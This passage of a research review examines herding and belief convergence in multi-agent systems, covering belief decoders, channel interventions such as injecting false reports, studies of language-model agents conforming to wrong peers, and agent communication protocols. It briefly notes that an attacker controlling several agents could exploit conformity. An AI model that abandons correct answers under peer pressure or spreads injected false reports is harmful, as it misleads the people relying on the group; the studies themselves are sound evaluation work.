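The best evidence that hidden states contain decodable information about beliefs comes from agents that act alone. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five types of recurrent network by Q-learning, calculated the correct belief for every history, and estimated the mutual information between these beliefs and the networks' hidden states. In one task, an agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down, then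 walks a corridor of length 50 and has to turn toward the treasure at the end. Mutual information and reward rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits of a possible 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

Lambrechts and colleagues did not study communicating teams, but two of their other findings limit what a decoder could recover from one. When they added variables irrelevant to the task, information about those variables fell during training. A network trained for success may therefore discard whatever success doesn't require, which could include how much evidence it has or whether a teammate supplied it. Information about the belief was also lower when the agents acted more randomly than usual. A decoder is therefore likely to be least reliable in unusual episodes, and failures are often unusual.

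A decoder may also detect something that only resembles a belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares its probes with shuffled beliefs, random beliefs and the model's next-token predictions. In one of its 40 test processes, the beliefs and the predictions are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could show which of them the model represents. In the grid search, a decoder could similarly be detecting an agent's planned route instead of its belief.

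Training the decoder on the true target can also hide herding. Suppose that agents that have settled on a cell behave as if they were certain, but are right in only 65% of episodes. The best prediction from their hidden states gives that cell a probability of 65%, so the decoder's output does not show the agents' overconfidence. One remedy is to train the decoder on the beliefs that lone agents should hold given their own observations, and then apply it to agents that receive messages. However, the messages may produce hidden states unlike any in the decoder's training data.

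A decoder can find information that the agent does not use. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a language model that moves through a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. The model sees the whole grid at every step. The researchers fitted probes for the model's location, the key and the door, and inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each state. They then measured how much less valuable the chosen action was than the best action, given the decoded belief.

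That loss averaged 0.467 before the model reasoned about its move and 0.268 afterwards. The entropy of the decoded belief rose from 1.49 to 2.09 nats over the same interval, so the actions fitted the belief better even though the belief was less precise. The loss remained when every probe was correct (0.514 before reasoning, 0.288 after). In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Editing the internal activations gave only limited control over the action, while transplanting reasoning text from another decision redirected it.

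The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 45% of held-out actions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions. Okcu and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a similar gap between decoded beliefs and actions in games with hidden information.

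This weakness is especially serious for herding. In an information cascade, an agent ignores its own evidence. That evidence may well remain in the hidden state, in which case the decoded beliefs would show the agents disagreeing even though they are herding. Decoded beliefs should therefore also be checked against what the agents do.

### Readable beliefs by design

Designers can instead build agents whose beliefs they can display. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020), a speaker that sees a whole map guides a listener that sees one pixel in each direction. A flag stands in one of two corridors, and the listener has time to explore only one. The listener's network turns each message into a prediction of what the listener will see later, and a decoder draws that prediction as an image. The images showed which corridor the listener expected to take,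 though only coarsely, and success fell sharply when the flag was farther away.

The design also assumes a trustworthy speaker. Its guiding principle is that a listener should act on a report as if it had seen what was reported. Double counting starts when agents don't discount second-hand evidence, and a team built this way would have no reason to discount it. An observer could still watch a false belief spread.

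Agents that use language can report a probability for each answer. *Consilience* (2026) uses these probabilities to compute a measure of disagreement based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, without assuming that they are calibrated. An ordinary trained network needs an extra output to report such probabilities, and that output may have little influence on what the agent does.

An outside observer can also work without access to the agents' hidden states. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) trains a network to recover the state of a game from the agents' messages and actions, and checks the result by testing whether it reproduces those actions. If a team is herding, such a method might recover a state in which the team's moves would make sense but the target is in the wrong cell. Because it recovers one state for the whole team, it cannot show whether the agents disagree.

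### Intervening on the channel

Interventions avoid the problem of unused information because they measure what the agents do. The simplest is to mute the channel. An evaluator replays a lost episode from an early step without messages. If the agents gather at an empty cell only when they can communicate, the messages caused the convergence. Averaged over many episodes, the effect is

P(gather at an empty cell | messages) − P(gather at an empty cell | no messages).

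A trained network may fail when its usual inputs are removed, so it is safer to replace messages with ones the sender might have sent in a similar situation before it had heard from anyone. The comparison does not establish that the agreement was unwarranted, because a team that correctly pools misleading evidence will also gather at the wrong place. The evaluator therefore still needs the pooled belief.

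A stronger test inserts a false report. The evaluator records the message an agent sends when it has found the target in a particular cell, then plays it to one receiver in an episode where that cell is empty. The recording must come from the same team and a similar situation, since a learned code can vary with both. The evaluator then tracks how many agents turn towards the cell, whether their own messages divert others, and how long they take to give up after one of them has seen that the cell is empty. For comparison, the evaluator inserts a routine message at the same point in another copy of the episode.

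Following the false report at first is reasonable if detections were always true in training. The agents are herding if their confidence grows as they repeat the report to each other, or if they keep returning to the cell after a teammate has found nothing there. With a code that has no message for "not there", such as C2's, the teammate cannot warn them.

The test shows how a team reacts to errors the evaluator chose, which may be rare in actual use. It cannot show how often herding occurs by itself.

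### Evidence from untrained groups

No published experiment appears to have measured herding or belief convergence in teams trained on task reward. The nearest measurements come from groups of language models without such training. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), agents began with answers people had given before a discussion. On one version of the task, agents built on a reasoning model reached near-total consensus, and 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

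A result in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) shows how useful herding could arise in such groups. With three agents, adding a third round of discussion raised the share of wrong answers that the agents corrected from 17.8% to 43.5%, and the share of right answers that they abandoned from 1.5% to 21.5%. If right and wrong starting answers are equally common, the net gain in right answers rises from 16.3 to 22.0 per 100 answers of each kind. In that case, a reward for accuracy would favour the third round, even though it makes agents about 14 times as likely to abandon a right answer.

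### An experiment that would decide

The experiment should train teams on the grid search under the same bit limit as the hand-designed protocols, with silence and full sharing as baselines and 25 training runs per condition. One version should keep the greedy movement and fusion rules so that only the messages are learned. Another should train everything, with a time limit under 200 steps when four agents must arrive. Otherwise a good team would never fail, leaving no failures to classify.

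Three factors would vary. Teams would need either two or four agents at the target, because if the argument about useful herding is right, there should be more of it with four. They would train either with perfect sensors or with occasional false detections. They would be rewarded for success alone, for success and calibration, or for success and diversity. That makes 12 conditions and 300 training runs for each version.

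For calibration, each agent needs an output that gives a distribution bᵢ over the target's location. The reward becomes

R = success + λ × the average over agents of log bᵢ(c*),

where λ sets the weight of the added term. An agent maximises the expected logarithm by reporting the probability that its evidence supports. The term also separates failures that a success reward treats alike. An agent with a uniform belief over 2,500 cells scores −7.8, while one that puts 99.9% on a wrong cell and spreads the rest evenly scores about −14.7. In teams without this reward, the same output can serve as a decoder, provided that training it does not alter the rest of the network.

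A diversity term could reward the average JSD between agents until one of them finds the target. This reward is easier to abuse, because agents can earn it by disagreeing for no reason. For single agents, Lambrechts and colleagues suggest rewarding hidden states that carry more information about the correct belief.

After training, every team should face ordinary episodes and episodes with one false detection. Teams trained with perfect sensors never encountered a false detection, so they could not have learned to recover from one, and a low rate of herding in ordinary episodes would not predict how they respond. The agent with the faulty reading may see at its next look that the cell is empty, but its teammates have already received the report, and the team recovers only if some agent can withdraw it.

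An episode should count as herding only if the decoded beliefs agree on a wrong cell, the agents walk towards that cell, and they are clearly more confident in it than the pooled belief justifies. The agreement should also disappear in a copy of the episode with substituted messages. To validate these measurements, researchers could train a recurrent network to imitate C2, whose beliefs they know, and check whether the decoder recovers those beliefs.

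| Result for teams rewarded only for success | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Herding is rare in ordinary episodes and after false detections | Training removed it, at least for these errors |
| Herding is rare in ordinary episodes but common after false detections in teams trained with perfect sensors | Training removed it only in situations like those it covered |
| Success is high, but most remaining failures are herding | A high success rate conceals it |
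| Decoded beliefs and actions point to different cells | The decoder cannot settle the matter, and only the interventions count |

If calibration reduced herding without lowering success, that would show the success reward had neither favored nor penalized herding. If success also fell, herding had been helping the team, and an operator would have to decide how many successes to give up for fewer false agreements.

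## Herding among language-model agents

In a group of language models, people usually choose the channel by deciding which agents see whose answers, in what form and when. Training determines how each model responds to what it reads, so the fusion step is learned, though rarely from a reward for the team's success. Experiments with such groups therefore measure how strongly models herd without training for the team's task.

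### Forty-eight songs in seventeen worlds

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, an experiment with people that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Music Lab's participants sampled unfamiliar songs and could download them. Only some saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

For the new experiment, a music generator produced 48 songs, so that no model could have met them in training. The agents got only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona, consisting of an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided for each whether to recommend it. Then the next agent took its turn. For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues set up 17 separate populations, which they call worlds:

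- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order and learned nothing about each other's choices.
- In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far.
- In eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents each, the most recommended songs also stood at the top of the list.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. All counts started at zero, so any popularity came from the agents themselves.

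If song i receives rᵢ of the R recommendations in world w, its market share is p_w(i) = rᵢ/R. Divergence measures how much these shares differ from the shares p_ind in the independent world. It is calculated as KL(p_w‖p_ind), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also used to define the JSD.

For this measure, Hashemi and colleagues add 0.5 to every song's count, because a song with no recommendations in the independent world would otherwise make the result infinite. Unpredictability measures how much the influence worlds differ from each other:

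U = the average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)| over all 48 songs and all 28 pairs of worlds j and k.

Suppose there are only two songs, and each gets half the recommendations in the independent world. If the first song gets 90% in every influence world, the divergence is about 0.37 nats, but the unpredictability is 0 because seeing the counts changes the outcome in the same way each time. If the first song gets 90% in half of the influence worlds and 10% in the others, the divergence is the same, but the unpredictability is high because accidents among the early choices decide which song wins.

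### How far the models drifted

Every model diverged from its independent choices under both weak and strong influence. Mean divergence was about nine times the human benchmark under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as much as those that do under weak influence, and 3.2 times as much under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence nearly matched the human benchmark, while that of Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model tested, was more than eight times as high as the benchmark.

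The gap between models and people is smaller in unpredictability. Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people on average, and three of them fell just below the human level under strong influence. The gaps in divergence and unpredictability may differ partly because the models' independent choices were more uneven. Divergence rises steeply when a song that few chose independently becomes popular, and the models had more such songs. The factor of nine therefore probably overstates how much more readily the models followed each other.

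Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's success in an influence world. They correlated the song's share in the independent world with its final share in the influence world, and its share among the first 30 agents in the influence world with its share among all later agents there. The table gives the correlations.

| Population | Weak: independent share | Weak: first 30 agents | Strong: independent share | Strong: first 30 agents |
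|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Other models | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

When Gemma 3 4B agents were under strong influence, the choices of the first 30, about 4% of the population, almost completely determined the songs' ranking, and the songs' appeal to independent agents hardly mattered. People's early choices had a similar effect only when the list was sorted by popularity.

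The human populations also corrected themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's sequence of choices in half and correlated the counts in each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the correlation rose in 15 of 16 worlds, on average from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the models, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. A model that herds little has less to correct, so a small change is not always a failure. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs might have brought corrections.

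More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between divergence and a composite index of model ability was −0.851. Under weak influence it was −0.551, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The reasoning models scored much higher on average (32.0 against 11.4), so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

The results did not support two alternative explanations for the herding, list position and sampling randomness. Most of the models chose about equally often from every position in a randomly ordered list, so a preference for the top cannot explain most of the strong-influence results. People did prefer the top, which probably accounts for some of their apparent herding. Lowering the randomness of the models' sampling did not reduce herding. Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four did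 reduce it, though the pattern across models remained.

Agents had to say whether they would recommend a song to others. This question has no correct answer, and the number of earlier recommendations is reasonable evidence of what others like. A high divergence therefore proves that agents followed each other, but not that they were wrong to. The agents exchanged no messages beyond the counts, and each population consisted of copies of one model. The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to different songs, downloaded rather than recommended them, and chose how many to sample. Hashemi and colleagues say that attributing the difference to the models would require a human experiment with the same materials.

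### A test that needs no access to internal states

The parallel-worlds method uses only the agents' choices, so it also works for trained agents whose beliefs nobody can decode. An evaluator runs the same population without the communication channel to see what the agents choose on their own, then runs it many times with the channel to see whether small chance events at the start determine the result.

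In the grid search, the evaluator would fix the target's location and the agents' starting corners, and vary only the random choices. If silent agents end up scattered while communicating agents gather at an empty cell that differs from run to run, the gathering must depend on early messages and not on anything the agents observed about the target. Repeated runs are needed to show that the outcome was arbitrary, because muting the channel in a single failed episode can show only that messages changed the outcome.

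The method can miss herding when all the agents share a bias, because they may persuade each other of the same wrong answer every time. Unpredictability would then be zero, and only the divergence from the independent world would reveal the change. But divergence also rises when agents pool their evidence well, so for questions with a correct answer, the evaluator has to check whether communication moved the group towards the truth. The system must also be easy to restart from the same conditions, which is simple in a simulator but may be impossible once the agents are deployed.

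### When an agent gives up its answer

Other experiments use questions with known answers and control the information an agent receives. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) gave GPT-4o mini multiple-choice questions, then showed it an answer supposedly from another agent, which they had picked from the model's own ranking of the options. The model changed its answer in 48% of cases when the peer named the model's second choice, and in 29% when the peer named its last choice. It switched most often when it had given its own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one.

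Cho and colleagues call the probability of the peer's answer "perceived confidence", but it measures how plausible the model found that answer before any peer had named it. The result may mean only that the model abandons close decisions more easily than clear ones, as a sensible agent would. Their test of presentation order is better evidence of a flaw. The model switched more often when the prompt listed the peers who disagreed with it before those who agreed, even though the peers and their opinions, and therefore the evidence, were the same.

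Cho and colleagues also let five copies of the model answer difficult questions and then see each other's answers. The table covers questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with about ten options per question. The researchers counted a group as right only if all five agents agreed on the right answer. They do not report the share of unanimous groups that were right, but it can be calculated by dividing the share of all groups that were right by the share that were unanimous.

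| Condition | Unanimous | Unanimous and right | Right, if unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers without reasoning | 13% | 4% | 31% |
| Separate answers with reasoning | 28% | 23% | 82% |
| After seeing peers, random format | 56% | 18% | 32% |
| After seeing peers, most persuasive format | 54% | 29% | 54% |

Groups were most often correct in the persuasive format, in which highly educated peers gave reasons and dissenters came first. But agents that reasoned separately and agreed were right far more often than agents that agreed after talking, partly because separate agents agree mainly on easier questions. Even so, an observer who knows only that five agents gave the same answer should trust it much more if the agents could not see each other's answers.

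Peers do more harm than good if they talk agents out of right answers more often than they correct wrong ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions. Each model answered alone, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers' answers were mixed. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the peers' answers were mixed. Qu and colleagues conclude from these increases of 47.3 and 18.8 percentage points that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

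However, the mixed group is not a neutral baseline, because three of its members gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most votes. Mixed peers therefore already helped wrong models correct themselves and right models keep their answers, which makes the increase in corrections look smaller and the increase in errors look larger. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost every time in both directions (95.5% and 98.2%). Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, which would limit how far peers can help. Some changes had nothing to do with peers' opinions, since the models revised 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure.

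A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, using four scripted peers that all gave the same answer. They measured each direction against the answer the model gave alone, without a mixed group. The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (difficult science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options).

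| Questions | Correct answers abandoned when peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.1% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 82.2% | 94.3% |

On all three sets, the models were easier to correct than to mislead, and they were most easily swayed where they were least able to check an answer. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between the models' accuracy and their conformity to wrong peers was −0.92. Model size made no measurable difference to conformity, but models that answered more questions correctly on their own conformed less, which agrees with the trend in the song experiment.

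### Groups that stay on the wrong side

A tendency to follow the majority can keep a group in a position that its members would not choose individually. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 copies of a model, each of which had to support one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent learned what all the others supported, then chose again which opinion to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

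Let m be the difference between the two camps as a share of the group, so that m is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone supports the first opinion. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here β is the strength of the pull towards the majority and h is the model's own bias. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. In a large group, opinions settle where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is at most 1, they settle at one point, on the side of the bias. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is weak enough, there is another stable point on the opposite side.

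With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the favoured opinion 69% of the time. But if more than about 72% of the agents start with the other opinion, support for it grows and settles at about 94%. For β = 2, a group can settle on the other opinion in this way as long as h is below about 0.27.

The region with a trap contained more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups on the side opposite to their bias, the equation correctly distinguished those that stayed there from those that returned. In another test, 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined a group of 50 and then left, and the group kept their opinion. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, however, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues describe the number of agents needed as small, but 35 is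 large relative to a group of 50.

The experimenters call a trapped group "misaligned", meaning that it supports the opinion it would have rejected if it had started evenly split. As with the songs, neither opinion has to be wrong. A trapped group withstands a good deal of contrary opinion, whereas a single public signal can reverse a group in an information cascade. The experimenters also imposed the initial imbalance, while in the song experiment it arose from the agents' own first choices.

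Network structure affects how quickly a group agrees. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, asked groups of seven agents whether 448 claims from a fact-checking website were true. Every agent saw the judgements, stated confidence and brief reasons of between two and six neighbours, for up to ten rounds. A hand-written rule then computed the agent's new position:

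s = [α p y + (1 − α) Σ pⱼyⱼ] / [α p + (1 − α) Σ pⱼ].

Here y is 1 if the agent judges the claim false and 0 otherwise, p is its confidence, the sums run over its neighbours, and α is the weight it gives itself. The agent's new judgement is "false" if s is at least 0.5.

With α = 0.75, groups of GPT-4o agents were right on 79% of claims when each agent had two neighbours and 85% when each had six, compared with 70% for a single agent. The groups with six neighbours also needed fewer rounds to agree (3.4 instead of 5.1). Han and colleagues say only that the standard errors were below 0.09, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. They also found that groups were more often confidently wrong when agents had many neighbours and gave little weight to their own judgement.

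The design does not isolate the effect of the network, because the rule adds up the neighbours' weights. If all agents are equally confident and α is 0.75, an agent keeps its judgement when two neighbours disagree with it but gives it up when six do. Adding links therefore also increases the pressure on each agent to conform. A rule that averaged the neighbours' weights would separate this pressure from the effect of the network.

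When α is 1, the fusion rule ignores an agent's neighbours, and Han and colleagues call such agents fully independent. Yet at this setting, GPT-4o agents with six neighbours agreed after 2.9 rounds, faster than at any lower value of α. The agents had read their neighbours' reports before stating their own judgements, so those judgements were already influenced by the neighbours. A designer can't remove this influence through the fusion rule, because the rule applies only after the model has read the reports.

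Mixed groups of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o converged more slowly than groups that used only one model. In groups with a central agent, that agent agreed more often with copies of itself than with a different model, even when the different model was more accurate. Copies may agree because they make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that their answer is correct.

Debates, in which agents exchange arguments over several rounds, have given mixed results. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which debate improved factual accuracy and a 2025 study in which accuracy fell as agents abandoned correct answers.

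### Whether mitigation only moves the error

Telling an agent to resist peer pressure can help it keep correct answers, but it may also make the agent ignore justified corrections. Hussain and Nielbo therefore score each remedy on resistance, the share of correct answers a model keeps when all its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it replaces when all its peers are right.

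Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that demand an immediate answer, and with all five, a gain in either resistance to wrong peers or receptivity to right ones came with a loss in the other. On MMLU, the strongest existing method, Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. A prompt they wrote to avoid this tradeoff told the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name, but it still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. On each set of questions, the averages for the five prompts and for no intervention lie close to a straight line. Within single models, too, more resistance nearly always went with less receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo argue that the model cannot tell a confident wrong peer from a confident right one, so a change of wording can only shift how much it trusts both.

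Asking the model to reason through the question before answering sometimes did better. On 20 MMLU subjects whose answers can be worked out, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither significantly, and on GPQA and SimpleQA it raised one while lowering the other, as the prompts did. Reasoning seems to help when the model can derive the answer without relying on its peers. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the results, though an independent rater who knew only the criterion classified 56 of the 57 the same way. The peers were scripted and the models answered only once after hearing them, so the trade-off could differ in a long exchange.

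Qu and colleagues likewise found that reasoning was not a general remedy. Step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all peers were wrong, and a further round of reflection made models less likely to change their answers at all. Cho and colleagues told agents to be "agreeable" or "stubborn", and on MMLU-Pro the agents changed 55% of their answers either way. How the designers presented the peers in the prompt mattered more, moving that rate between 36% and 63%.

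Making agents more resistant to majorities helps only if majorities are wrong often enough. On MMLU, reflection improves accuracy if a correct agent faces a unanimous wrong group at least 1.9 times as often as a wrong agent faces a unanimous right one. In ordinary groups, the second situation is probably more common. If five agents are each right 75% of the time and err independently, a given agent will be wrong while the other four are right in 7.9% of cases, and right while the other four are wrong in 0.3%. Copies of one model share many errors, which narrows this gap, and an attacker who controls several agents could reverse it.

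When most agents in a group are competent, being receptive to each other's answers probably corrects more errors than it introduces. Rewarding the agents for team success could therefore make them more willing to follow a unanimous group, and so easier to mislead in the rare cases where the whole group is wrong.

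## Fixed formats and trained channels between language models

The agents in those experiments received counts, answers and written reasons as text. Engineers who build such groups also have to choose a message format, and they can replace text altogether. Standard formats include Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). Latent channels pass a model's internal numerical states to another model instead of text. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a latent channel that works without training. *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffMAS, which trains a latent channel.

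### What each option fixes

A standard format specifies the fields of a message and how software addresses and delivers it. In A2A, agents send small structured requests over the web, and each publishes a card that lists its abilities. ACP can give a task an identifier and a status that other agents can look up. Neither format determines what an agent claims, when it claims it or how a receiver weighs it. In the grid search, an A2A message could contain a best guess, a five-cell summary or a complete observation. C2, the protocol that sends five cells at every step, could run over A2A or ACP, and its fusion rule would amplify the same five cells either way.

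Delivery software can keep a server from acting twice on a repeated request. The sender attaches a key to the request, and the server acts only once on each key. But the key identifies only the request, so it can't reveal that two different messages contain the same evidence. If a teammate passes on a discovery in its own words, the report has a new key, and the receiver may still count the discovery twice unless the designer adds a field for the origin of each claim.

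| Option | What people fix | What training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A2A or ACP | Message fields, addressing and delivery | Nothing |
| Free text | Usually who writes to whom and when | The meaning of words and the response to them, mostly from pretraining |
| LatentMAS | The order of the agents and which internal states they pass on | The meaning of the states and the response to them, from pretraining |
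| DiffMAS | As LatentMAS | As LatentMAS, then adjusted on questions with known answers |

A system can combine these options, for example by sending free text in an A2A message. A selector could also learn from past results which format to use for each link.

### Comparing delivery formats

Du, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ProtocolBench*, compared A2A and ACP with two other formats. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) adds verified identities and end-to-end encryption, and Agora attaches messages to a description of the procedure that the agents are following. The benchmark has four measures: task success, delay, message overhead in bytes, and robustness when agents fail. Du and colleagues kept the language model, the prompts and the agents' workflow the same and changed only the format. They used four tasks:

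- In document question answering, a planner sets up a small team that collects evidence and writes an answer.
- In the streaming queue, a coordinator distributes 1,000 questions among four workers.
- In failure recovery, eight agents in a ring search for answers, and every two minutes the experimenters shut down three of them, which later rejoin.
- In a medical conversation between two model "doctors", the experimenters try to intercept or tamper with messages.

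The queue took 40.3 minutes with ACP and 55.0 with Agora, which is 36.5% longer. A2A was about as fast as ACP. The average time per question was higher with Agora than with ACP by nearly the same proportion (13.14 seconds compared with 9.66), because with four workers always busy, the total time is 250 times the average.

Encoding and decoding took at most 4 milliseconds per message with four workers, too little to explain the gap of 3.48 seconds. Du and colleagues attribute the delays to session handling and to Agora's extra step of selecting a procedure, but did not time these separately. The fastest question took 6.88 seconds with ACP and 0.24 seconds with ANP. Both runs used the same model, so something besides the format may have differed between them.

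In document question answering, teams completed an average of 9.29 tasks with A2A and 5.25 with ACP. This is a surprisingly large effect for a delivery format, and the results include no margin of error. Du and colleagues mention three runs in an earlier version of the paper, *Which LLM MultiAgent Protocol to Choose?*, and note that A2A's success varied more. ANP and Agora had all five of the security features tested, while A2A and ACP lacked two. The results tables omit message overhead, one of the four measures.

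None of the measures covers the agents' beliefs, their confidence, or whether they agreed because of evidence or copying. A language model grades the teams' work for factual accuracy and reasoning, but a low grade could mean that the agents agreed on a wrong answer, disagreed, or lost a message. The failure-recovery task is even less informative about belief quality, because its prompt tells agents to be generous in reporting that they have found an answer. Du and colleagues therefore treat the share of answers found as a sign that messages still get through, not as a measure of correctness.

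### A selector that does not learn

Du and colleagues also built ProtocolRouter, which assigns a format to each part of a system. They called it "learnable" in an earlier version of the paper but "constraint-aware" in the version published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. ProtocolRouter consists of a language model with a fixed prompt and a set of rules. The rules exclude formats that lack a required feature, then settle ties by preference or by average performance in earlier tests. Du and colleagues describe no training, so ProtocolRouter is not an example of learned selection.

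ProtocolRouter chose the format that experts considered correct for 71.2% of 180 components, and for 81.7% when it could also use performance data. Its best-known result is an 18.1% faster recovery from failures, 6.55 seconds compared with 8.00 for the best single format. However, the best single format was A2A, which ProtocolRouter had also chosen, so the improvement must come from differences in the software or between runs. ProtocolRouter mixed formats only in document question answering, where it completed 9.90 tasks on average, compared with 9.29 for A2A, with about the same quality grade.

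### From one model's attention to the next model's input

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every token. Attention weights tokens as TarMAC weights messages, by comparing the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and taking a weighted average of their values. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. New tokens depend on earlier ones only through this cache, so a model can continue from another model's cache as if it had processed the other model's input itself.

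In LatentMAS, each agent except the last thinks without writing words. Normally a model turns its final hidden state h into a score for each token, picks a token, and feeds it back as the next input. LatentMAS skips the choice of token and feeds back

e = hW, with W ≈ W_out⁺W_in.

Here W_in is the matrix of input vectors for tokens, W_out is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and W_out⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which approximately reverses that step. After a set number of such latent steps, the agent hands its cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own at every layer:

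K₂ ← [K₁; K₂] and V₂ ← [V₁; V₂].

The cache contains the first agent's input and latent steps. The last agent reads everything that has accumulated and writes the answer in text.

This works directly only if the agents use the same model, because different models encode information differently. *Agent Primitives* (2026) therefore tests only such agents, and it renumbers the positions in the joined caches so that they form one sequence. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a network to translate one model's cache for another. Other channels transmit less than a full cache. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists methods that send hidden states or weighted averages of token vectors, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of a single layer.

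### Reported gains in accuracy and speed

Across nine benchmarks, Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than the baselines, used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens and ran 4 to 4.3 times as fast. It reduced token use more consistently than it improved accuracy. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, LatentMAS with an 8-billion-parameter model used 490 tokens, compared with 2,085 for the text-based team, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.8% compared with 99.1%.

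*Cache-to-Cache* reports accuracy about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than with text exchange and a 2.5-fold increase in speed. The method uses a large translation network and requires both models to have the same context. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) designed a smaller network that sends a summary of what the receiver does not yet know. When both models had the same context, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than *Cache-to-Cache*'s 956-megabyte network. When the contexts differed, the method ran 8.5 times as fast as text, and the share of exactly correct answers rose by 23%. Rossi and colleagues describe these experiments as early.

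Later tests by Yu and colleagues were less favourable to these channels. They ran LatentMAS with five models on six benchmarks. It beat an untrained text team in 20 of the 30 comparisons, tied in three and lost in seven. *Cache-to-Cache* solved no problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, although the same models working alone solved 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that its training data, mostly instruction-following examples, had not prepared it for long chains of reasoning.

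### Training the channel

DiffMAS keeps LatentMAS's basic design but trains it. Each agent reads the question and the stored states of all earlier agents, then adds a fixed number of states without overwriting any. Training minimises

L(θ) = −log p_θ(y* | x, Z),

where x is the question, Z is the accumulated states, y* is the correct answer and θ is a small set of added weights. The rest of the model stays fixed. The signal comes from correct answers rather than from a reward for the team's success. Because every step from the first agent's states to the last agent's output is differentiable, the error can flow back through the channel, as it does in DIAL. For mathematics and science, Yu and colleagues trained on only 210 problems.

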